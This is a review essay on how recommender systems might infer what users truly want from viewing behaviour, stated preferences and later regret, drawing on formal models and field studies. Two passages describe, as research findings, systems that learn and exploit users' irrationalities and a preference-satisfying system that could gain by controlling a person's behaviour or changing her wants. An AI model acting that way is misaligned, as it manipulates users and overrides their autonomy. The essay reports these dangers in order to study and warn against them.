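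The program considers many combinations of beliefs, rewards, steepness, noise and foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given what a person did. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. A model without temptation inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

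Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error is seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the model's answer. But it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

People's explanations also depended on what they already knew about the walker. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop better than the other.

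This approach has to assume that the undiscounted total is what a person really prefers. That assumption favours Ruth's noon choice over her midnight one, and as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, the pattern of her choices can't justify this. Even a correct account of how people weigh the future may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about their rewards to identify the best course of action.

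### Why behaviour can't separate reward from irrationality

A more general result applies to every choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. The result is a *policy* π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

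p(R) = π

To make the learner's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the learner already knows the policy π perfectly. The learner only has to work out which planner and reward function produced π.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour on its own therefore doesn't rule out a single reward function. If Ruth's policy is to watch gambling clips late at night, all of these explanations fit it:

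- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants in each situation is exactly what she does.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and in each situation she picks the option that is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing in particular, and this is simply how she behaves.

Each one predicts what she will do on every future night, so no observation of her behaviour could separate them.

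When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. They show that the three explanations above are among the simplest, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else.

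We also can't use simplicity to tell whether she loves the clips or hates them. Suppose we take any sensible account of her wants and biases, reverse every reward, and make her planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel out, so the new account predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They argue for this but call it a conjecture, and the point about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

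A wrong guess could lead to high *regret*, which is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an AI system adopts, some reward function would give it at least half of the largest possible regret. Without an assumption about the planner, the person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

The theorem can't be dismissed just because nobody seriously believes that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants. The two researchers accept that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, and they call these *normative assumptions*. Designers can use such assumptions too, but they can't claim that the result came from the data alone.

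Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because typing "I want to stop" is also something she does, and so part of her policy. To learn from it, a system still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, at least in some conditions, though this is much safer than assuming that they always want what they watch.

### What breaks the tie

Researchers have several ways to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Each adds something to the record of what a person did.

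| What designers add | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random, and rarer when more is at stake | What she picks most often is what she prefers | It counts a steady craving as a preference |
| Errors have a known form, such as hyperbolic discounting | Costly detours and abandoned plans reveal what tempts her | Someone must still decide which of her conflicting preferences counts |
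| Choices made with a correct view of the options are reliable | Evidence of misperception identifies the choices to exclude | She may understand her options and still be unable to stop |
| Calm, informed statements are mostly sincere | They indicate which of several possible aims she has | She may misremember, or say what sounds good |
| Evidence of how she reached the choice | The same act can follow from different reasoning | Researchers may misread what they find |

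Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the last row with a poker player who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and call because she thinks the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that his cards are better. Her call is the same either way. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances were good, we would know that she wanted the money. But to see this, we would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

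One more measurement would settle most of the question in the 80% example. At a random sample of Ruth's choices, the app could ask how long she thinks she has been watching and what she expects to see next. If she were badly mistaken in half of them, and picked A in 95% of those, the designers would have grounds for the estimate of 0.62. They would still be assuming that no other impairment affected her choices.

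### How longer sessions can leave users worse off

The choices so far have been between separate options, but a feed mostly records how long someone stays. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what a company that cared only about its users' happiness could learn from that record. They model each user as two decision-makers. *System 2* looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's own. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, as when someone reaches for one more crisp.

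The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants to go on. The paper calls this the content's *span*.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item without giving system 2 a say. The paper calls this *moreishness*.

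A session has two phases. In the first, the user watches items she wants to watch. After each item, she wants to continue with probability q, which puts her back where she started. If L is the expected number of items in this phase, then L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q). She gains v − W from each item.

The second phase begins when she has had enough. She leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1, but with probability p she watches another one and faces the same chance again. If M is the expected number of extra items, then M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). Each of these gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives:

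Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, system 2 decides not to open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that the company tries two changes to Ruth's feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
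| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Longer span | 0.857 | 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to eight. One halves Ruth's utility and the other raises it by half. A company that sees only average session lengths can't tell which change it has made.

If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions get longer until p reaches 0.833. At that point the average session is ten items long and Ruth gains nothing from it. Any further increase would leave her worse off than if she had stayed away, so she stops using the app. The company would see her sessions grow steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who abruptly delete their accounts.

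Making content more moreish isn't always harmful, because clips that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Engagement can also mislead designers even when nobody acts on impulse. With p at 0 and W still at 1, Ruth watches two items and gains 4 if v is 3 and q is 0.5. If v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, she watches five items and gains only 2.5. This happens when a series of long tutorials replaces one short video that would have answered her question. She chose every tutorial competently, so a designer who looked only for impairment would miss the problem. The researchers prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

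Other evidence can show which kind of content a feed contains. If sessions get longer but fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. It is probably also moreish if many people leave as soon as the app offers a break, since this suggests that they were no longer watching by choice. If autoplay makes people watch celebrity gossip for much longer but has less effect on science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and his co-authors add that these conclusions depend on a designer's understanding of how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the data can't provide.

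They also suggest asking a small number of users how satisfied they were. In the more moreish feed above, their formulas give sessions of ten items an average utility of about 2 and sessions of twenty items about 5, because most of the longer sessions happen on nights when Ruth wanted to watch a lot. A company that saw higher satisfaction after longer sessions might conclude that it should lengthen sessions further, although the change that produced this feed halved her utility. It would discover this loss by comparing average satisfaction before and after the change.

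The model describes overconsumption better than addiction. It assumes that users always open the app deliberately, after accurately predicting how the session will go, and that past viewing doesn't strengthen later urges. It fits Ruth when she means to watch for twenty minutes and stays for ninety, but it fits Daniel badly if he opens his gambling app on impulse or if each night of gambling makes the next one harder to resist.

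### Return visits as evidence

If behaviour within a session is ambiguous, what the user does afterwards may be clearer. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four researchers at Meta, proposes learning from when people come back. It cites evidence that people also return on impulse, so it doesn't treat every return as a sign of value. It assumes that the effects of impulse fade quickly while those of real value last.

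They use a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. With some of the symbols changed, the rate at which a user returns at a given time is:

rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [a₁ × d₁ × exp(−d₁ × t) + a₂ × d₂ × exp(−d₂ × t)]

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visiting and t is the time since each past session. Each session directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through its value, and both numbers depend on what she watched. The impulse effect fades at rate d₁ and the value effect at rate d₂, and the model requires d₁ to be larger.

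Suppose d₁ is 2 per day and d₂ is 0.1 per day, so that impulse visits come half a day later on average and visits for value come ten days later. A session of gambling clips has a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.1, and a session of bicycle repair videos has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.5. Each session directly triggers 0.6 further visits on average, so a company that only counted visits would rate them equally. But most of the visits after the gambling clips come within a day or so, while most of those after the repair videos are spread over the following weeks. The method would infer from this timing that the repair videos were more useful to her.

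Agarwal and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, enough data on return times would separate the two effects. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes that people behave as the model describes. Return times alone wouldn't be enough without the model's assumption that lasting effects reflect value. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, where it recovered users' utility and produced better recommendations than a method based on engagement. These tests are evidence that the statistics work, but not that the assumption is true of real people.

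The paper explicitly leaves long-term addiction out of its model, and the assumption seems least safe there. If Daniel's gambling sessions create an urge that lasts for months, the method could count the urge as value. It could also undervalue content that solves a problem permanently. If one video teaches Ruth to fix her bicycle, she may have no reason to come back.

### How far ahead users must plan to correct an algorithm

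Users may also change their behaviour to teach the algorithm what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. In its model, system 2 determines whether the user accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm tries to maximise engagement and uses each acceptance or refusal to infer the user's type.

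One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Many other listeners want the singer, and everyone listens to the singer for longer, so the service recommends the singer by default. To get calm music, the woman has to turn down songs that she would partly enjoy.

Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 5 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 4. She weights a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 4 at every step, which is worth 4/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once and the service switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and 5 at every later step, which is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is greater than 4/5.

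Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps a person takes into account. In general, it must be greater than:

(value of what she wants) / (value of what she wants − value of what tempts her)

Here she must look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 4.5, she would have to look more than ten ahead, because each calm recommendation would gain her less and it would take more of them to make up for refusing the singer. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she accepts the singer every time and the algorithm never learns that she wanted anything else. The condition applies when other users' tastes dominate the recommendations. If enough listeners share her wishes, she can steer the service without looking so far ahead.

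A small extra signal makes this easier. Suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5, and people listen to the singer twice as long as to calm music. In the model, she can now press the button and still accept the singer about half the time without making the singer the more profitable recommendation. The step on which she corrects the algorithm is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to give up what she is offered now to communicate what she wants later.

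Shirali acknowledges that the model assumes a lot, namely that users know how rewarding each kind of content is for them and that the algorithm has a description of how each type of user behaves. A real service may also give a button press too little weight, as the earlier example of Ruth's feed showed. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat continued viewing as consent. Someone who keeps accepting gambling clips may dislike what her feed has become but not be thinking far enough ahead to change it. This is most likely when she is tired or tempted, so the people whose behaviour is the worst guide to what they want may also be the least able to correct their feeds.

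### When a system learns what people find hard to resist

Most of these methods try to estimate a person's weaknesses to correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system can use the same knowledge to exploit people. They conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and then deduce their values from behaviour.

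They simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Every video has five features that relate to preferences, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has a matching set of ten numbers for her tastes and susceptibilities. She is more likely to finish a video the more closely all ten match, but only the match with her preferences does her any good. Her reward is:

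10 − 100 × (distance between the video and her preferences)²

A reward of zero means that she would have been equally well off doing something else.

One system had complete information about the users and recommended the video they were most likely to finish. On average, the 150 simulated users finished about 77% of its recommendations and received a reward of about −2.4 per day. Another system recommended the video that best fitted their preferences. They finished only about 46% of its recommendations but received a reward of about +3 per day.

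The researchers also tested systems that were optimised for finished videos but had only partial information at the start. The system initially given only users' preferences did them the least harm, but users' reward fell as it learned their irrationalities. The system initially given only users' irrationalities at first exploited them as much as possible, but became less harmful as it learned what users liked. Over time, the results of both systems moved towards those of the system that had full information.

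The simulation can't show how exploitable real people are, because Gorman and Armstrong built in the rule that irrationalities attract viewers without benefiting them. It also supports a warning about a system's objectives more than one about its knowledge of users. Users got −2.4 from a fully informed system designed to get them to finish videos and +3 from one that served their preferences. A system with the right objective could use information about Ruth's susceptibility to cliffhangers to avoid sending her any late at night.

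But companies can change what a system optimises for more easily than they can remove what it has learned. Agarwal and colleagues' method gives each user two profiles, one of what she finds useful and one of what she finds moreish. A company could rank her feed by either. If advertising revenue fell, an engineer could raise the weight on the moreish profile without collecting new data.

A system that does aim to satisfy people's preferences can also be dangerous if it considers them irrational. In an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a system could expect to satisfy a person's preferences better by taking control of her behaviour, since it would then make none of her mistakes. It might also do better by changing her so that her wants were easier to satisfy. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination or mental integrity.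 A reward function inferred from Ruth's viewing could therefore correctly identify which videos are good for her and still give a system no reason to let her choose them herself.

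## How engagement and stated preferences compare with what people later endorse

A choice model requires an assumption about which of a person's choices are reliable. Researchers can test that assumption by asking people later whether they are glad of what they did.

People can judge the same evening in several ways. On Wednesday morning, Ruth could say that she enjoyed the clips, that they were a waste of time, and that she wants a stricter limit tonight, and mean all three. Researchers have asked people for each kind of judgment, at delays from a few seconds to several months, and the results don't all favour the same signal.

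### Limits that people set on their own phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a field experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads. All participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each of these services. Changes took effect the next day, and people who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately, so setting one was an advance commitment. The researchers didn't pay anyone to set limits, but over 12 weeks this group used the six services for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. About 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up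 $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

Keeping the limits is a form of later endorsement, because by the end participants had experienced weeks of lockouts and could have raised or removed any limit from the next day. They also said that their screen time was closer to their ideal, and that they were less likely to lose sleep or stay on the phone longer than they intended.

The evidence of benefit is weaker on other measures. *Digital addiction*, a follow-up policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that access to limits raised an index of well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over three weeks. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day and raised well-being by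 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, so people can be glad of a limit without becoming noticeably happier.

After the payments ended, people who had received them still used the services less than the others did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Allcott and his co-authors take this as evidence of habit, because using the services less for a while made people want to use them less later.

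They then used a model to estimate how much social media use results from self-control problems, which they define as using more now than one would have chosen in advance. They started from the 22 minutes that people cut when they could set limits. Since less use today also weakens tomorrow's habit, the model predicts that eliminating these problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. The two figures are roughly consistent if each minute of excess use leads, through habit, to another 0.54 minutes, because 22/(1 − 0.54) is about 48.

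This estimate treats the earlier choice as correct by definition. Bernheim and Rangel would first require evidence that people misperceived something when they made the later choice. The limits that people kept are better support for the earlier choice, because those people had experienced its consequences.

Participants also differed widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A company that discounted everyone's viewing time by 31% would therefore discount far too much for some users and far too little for others. The treatments were most helpful for people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down and for those who scored higher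 on questions about addiction, so people's answers help to tell these users apart.

The participants weren't representative of American adults, and the experiment began early in the pandemic, before short videos became as common as they are now. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect if people had needed to find it in a menu themselves.

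### Articles that people would ideally read

Limits reduce how much a person watches, but a feed also has to choose what to show her. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared two ways of choosing. They first asked 898 people to rate how much they would *actually* want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then used these ratings to train models to predict both answers for new people.

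In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and the system recommended one of the remaining ten. Depending on the participant's group, this was the article the model predicted they would most actually want, the one it predicted they would most ideally want, or a random one. Participants then chose whether to read the recommended article or one picked at random from the ten. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the people judging it weren't only those who had wanted to read it.

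The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on seven-point scales.

| Result | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
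| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Recommendations based on ideal preferences drew fewer clicks and gave less enjoyment, but people felt their time was better spent. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants also said they would pay more for the service based on ideal preferences, and they were more likely to think the company had their interests at heart.

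Which signal did better therefore depended on the later judgement being predicted. Asking people what they actually want to read is more useful for predicting enjoyment, while asking about their ideals is more useful for predicting whether they will feel better off.

Both models in this experiment learned from what people said, although people often describe it as a contest between engagement and stated preferences. A platform that learned from viewing time might have done worse than the "actual" model, because viewing time also includes time when people stay without wanting to.

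The result has another possible explanation. A person who thinks personal finance is a worthy subject may say that she would ideally read about it, and then say that reading about it made her better off, even if she got nothing from the article. The researchers asked participants for their views right after they had read a single article, so they couldn't tell whether participants still held those views a week later or had used the tips. The differences are also modest in absolute terms, since even the ideal recommendations scored near the middle of the scale.

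### Ranking a feed by what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

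Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by predicted engagement. But people rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the most recent ones, and they rated the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). People felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a newer study of X's feed, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that Democrats received more ragebait than others, for reasons that are unclear.

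Milli and her co-authors then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

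People's statements can accurately reflect what they want and still produce a feed that worries other people, which isn't evidence that the statements are impaired. If Ruth sincerely prefers posts that mock her opponents, a designer who removes them needs a reason other than her interests, such as the effects on public debate. Milli and colleagues tried a compromise that followed stated preferences but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced that hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

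The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users were willing to read. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They gave their opinions seconds after reading each tweet, so the study compares engagement with a considered rating, not with what people thought the next day.

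Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found less reason to fear that people would choose one-sided feeds. The 20 participants, Americans aged 19 to 24, first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind belonged in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't engage with the reliable ones any more.

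In interviews, the participants then built a feed for one of three invented people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Compared with a feed ranked by popularity, theirs had more trustworthy sources at the top and a similar mix of political views. But they were choosing for someone else, from 15 posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. People may recommend opposing views to an invented person but skip them in their own feeds, so Milli and colleagues' result is better evidence of what people want for themselves.

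The study also can't show how common it is for people's engagement to differ from their stated preferences, because the researchers excluded four people who had no such gap. They also set a low threshold for a gap. Participants met it if they engaged with unreliable news after giving that kind of post one coin or none, although splitting the ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25. The interviews are more useful for showing how users experience the gap. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving many similar ones.

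### Whether people can predict what they will like

Ruth's request for less gambling content is partly a prediction that she will be happier with less of it in her feed. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested a simpler kind of prediction, using records from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members to predict their ratings of particular films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member later rated the film, at least a day after making the prediction and typically about two months after.

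The researchers compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with three models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. *Matrix factorisation* describes each member and each film by a set of learned numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets match. An *item-neighbourhood* model predicts a rating from the member's ratings of similar films. A *combined* model uses all the other machine predictions and facts about the film and the member.

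| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 would mean no such relation. On this measure and on average error, the members beat every machine. The last column shows whether a predictor could tell which of two films a member would prefer. The members clearly beat MovieLens on this test, but their lead over the trained models was small enough to be due to chance.

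Members probably know things that their ratings don't record. They may have disliked the trailer, or heard about the film from a friend whose taste they trust. When Chen and colleagues added a member's guess about a film to all the information available to the algorithms, the average squared error fell by 26%. Earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so a system would have to ask members about the film they are considering.

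Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and those who answered may know their tastes unusually well. People also mostly watch films they have chosen, and only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating. The researchers found the same advantage when they gave more weight to guesses about films that had a realistic chance of being rated, but this can't show how well the people who never answered would have guessed.

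Alternatively, making a guess may have influenced the later rating. To test this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier but then said, apparently by mistake, that they hadn't seen. The new guesses couldn't have influenced the old ratings, and the correlation between the two was 0.67. The trained models predicted the ratings of these films, many of them old and widely rated, at least as well as the members did.

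These results seem to conflict with a long line of psychological research, which Chen and colleagues review. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell found in 1992 that people are bad at predicting how repeated exposure will change what they like. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert showed that people overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to future events. In 2009, Gilbert and his colleagues found that people predicted their enjoyment of an event, such as a speed date, more accurately from one stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. The participants believed the information would help them more.

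These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of prediction. A MovieLens member predicts how she will rate one film, usually of a familiar kind, after watching it once. Kahneman and Snell asked about repeated experience, and Wilson and Gilbert's work mostly concerns how long a feeling will last. Ruth may be quite good at predicting whether she will like the next clip but much worse at predicting how she will feel about the fortieth. The speed-dating result suggests that an app could help her by telling her how other people felt the morning after a similar night and leaving the decision to her.

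Chen and her co-authors also measured how much people liked something, which differs from whether they were glad to have watched it. Someone can give a film five stars and still regret starting it at one in the morning. Accurate rating predictions therefore help a system choose among films for someone who has decided to watch one, but they don't show whether she should watch anything.

### What people can't report about themselves

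A person may give an inaccurate explanation for an accurate verdict. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues share Gabriel's doubts about learning from revealed preferences. One of their examples is Netflix, where people fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

They nevertheless say that fully replacing behaviour with stated preferences "is not a solution", because people often know the result of an intuitive judgement but not the process behind it, and so can't explain what they prefer. For example, someone can tell that one plate of nachos looks better than another without knowing why.

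This objection applies to some statements more than others. MovieLens asked users for their overall judgment, as a number of stars, and the answers were useful. Asking Ruth why she watches slot-machine clips would probably be less useful, since she might say she likes the suspense when the real cause is autoplay. A general rule such as "less gambling content" falls between the two, because she has to work out which feature of her evenings she dislikes and could choose the wrong one.

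The watch list also shows that a stated preference can be aspirational. Someone may add a three-hour documentary to her list because she would like to be the kind of person who watches it on some other evening. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people read about sport or celebrities after work because they are too tired for anything else, although they care more about the economy or the climate. A system that sent such a person documentaries every night would follow her stated preference but fail to account for her tiredness. Morewedge and colleagues would therefore use both stated preferences and behavior as evidence, and pay particular attention to where the two disagree.

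### Plans for a session and regret afterwards

A plan for the next half hour may be easier to get right than a general rule. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) studied regret after social media use in *Before You Scroll Again*. For a week, 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates, wore a cheap smartwatch and let an app record their phone use. Together they answered questions about 1,445 social media sessions, soon after each one ended.

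The best predictor of regret was the gap between how long participants had intended to stay and how long they thought they had stayed. On its own, this gap had a coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.36 for session length. When the researchers considered both together, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the gap remained a strong predictor. Sessions at night and sessions that followed work on a productivity app also led to more regret, probably because people had something better to do.

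Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues review support the same reading. In one, covering more than 86,000 sessions of app use, the length of a session didn't predict how meaningful or problematic it felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit mattered more. In another, people rarely regretted sending messages or posting but often regretted scrolling through a feed. A third, which used more than 34,000 screenshots, found that people regretted their use most when they had drifted away from what they opened the phone to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions.

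Faulty memory could explain some of this gap. Participants reported it after the session, and someone who already regrets an hour of scrolling may wrongly remember planning to stay for only ten minutes. An app could avoid this problem by asking users at the start how long they plan to stay. If Ruth says "twenty minutes" and is still watching an hour and a half later, the designers have a record of her plan that her regret can't have altered. That record gives them a better reason to doubt that her viewing reflects what she wants than the ninety minutes alone would.

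The wording of such a question matters, because what people want, plan and expect can differ. In the phone-limit experiment, people without access to limits repeatedly underestimated their future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Many of them wanted to use their phones far less than they expected to. Participants due to be paid for cutting down also predicted correctly that they would use their phones less after the payments stopped. Yet they hardly cut down before the payments began, although someone acting on this knowledge of the habit would have started early. This is evidence against Becker and Murphy's model of a fully forward-looking addict. If an app asks "How long will you stay?", the user may therefore accurately forecast a session they don't want.

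Predicting regret before a session starts is harder. Ahmed and her co-authors trained models to pick out sessions with above-median regret. Given one session above the median and one below it, their best model would rank the pair correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With phone data alone, the figure was 73%, so the watch added almost nothing on average. The models met the researchers' standard for individual use for only 5 of the 19 people the researchers could test. Such a model could justify asking Ruth a question when she opens the app late at night, but it would be wrong too often to justify blocking her.

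### Choosing between algorithms

Some people would rather let users choose between ranking systems than ask them about individual items. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which system serves them better. He used lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10 instead of films or posts, because he could measure each participant's attitude to risk and use it to calculate what each lottery was worth to them.

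One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other subtracted what each lottery would cost an imaginary platform, so it favoured lotteries that people liked and that were cheap to provide. For example, a cautious participant might value a 70% chance of $5 almost as highly as a 50% chance of $10. The $5 lottery costs the platform $3.50 on average and the $10 lottery costs $5, so the algorithm that subtracted costs would rank the $5 lottery higher.

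Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, and chose lotteries with lower expected payouts when they used the platform's. Schleef then let them pay to improve their chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for the last ten choices. On average, they were willing to pay something for the one that served them, but how much each person would pay had little to do with how much they stood to gain from it.

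Twenty rounds with unfamiliar lotteries isn't much experience, and people may judge their own video feeds better after years of use. Lotteries also lack the features that make a feed hard to resist. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat someone's choice of an algorithm as proof that it suits them. Ruth can see that a feed contains slot-machine clips, but not what a ranking system has left out or whose interests influenced its weights.

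### Which statements predict later endorsement

People's statements seem most informative when they are specific and about something people can easily picture. People's guesses about a particular film predict how much they will like it, and they are likely to regret a session that runs longer than they planned. The reading they describe as ideal predicts which articles they will think were worth their time, though what they actually want to read predicts which ones they will enjoy. Their choice between two ranking systems is weaker evidence, at least when they have little experience with them.

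None of these researchers tested how users felt on later mornings about a standing setting for a whole category of content, which is what Ruth requested. The phone limits come closest, because people used them for weeks and kept them, but those limits restricted time, not subject matter. With Ruth's agreement, the app could apply her setting on a random half of evenings and ask her each morning whether she was glad of what she had watched. If she is no happier with what she watched on the evenings with fewer gambling clips, she may have asked for the wrong remedy, and a bedtime lock might suit her better.

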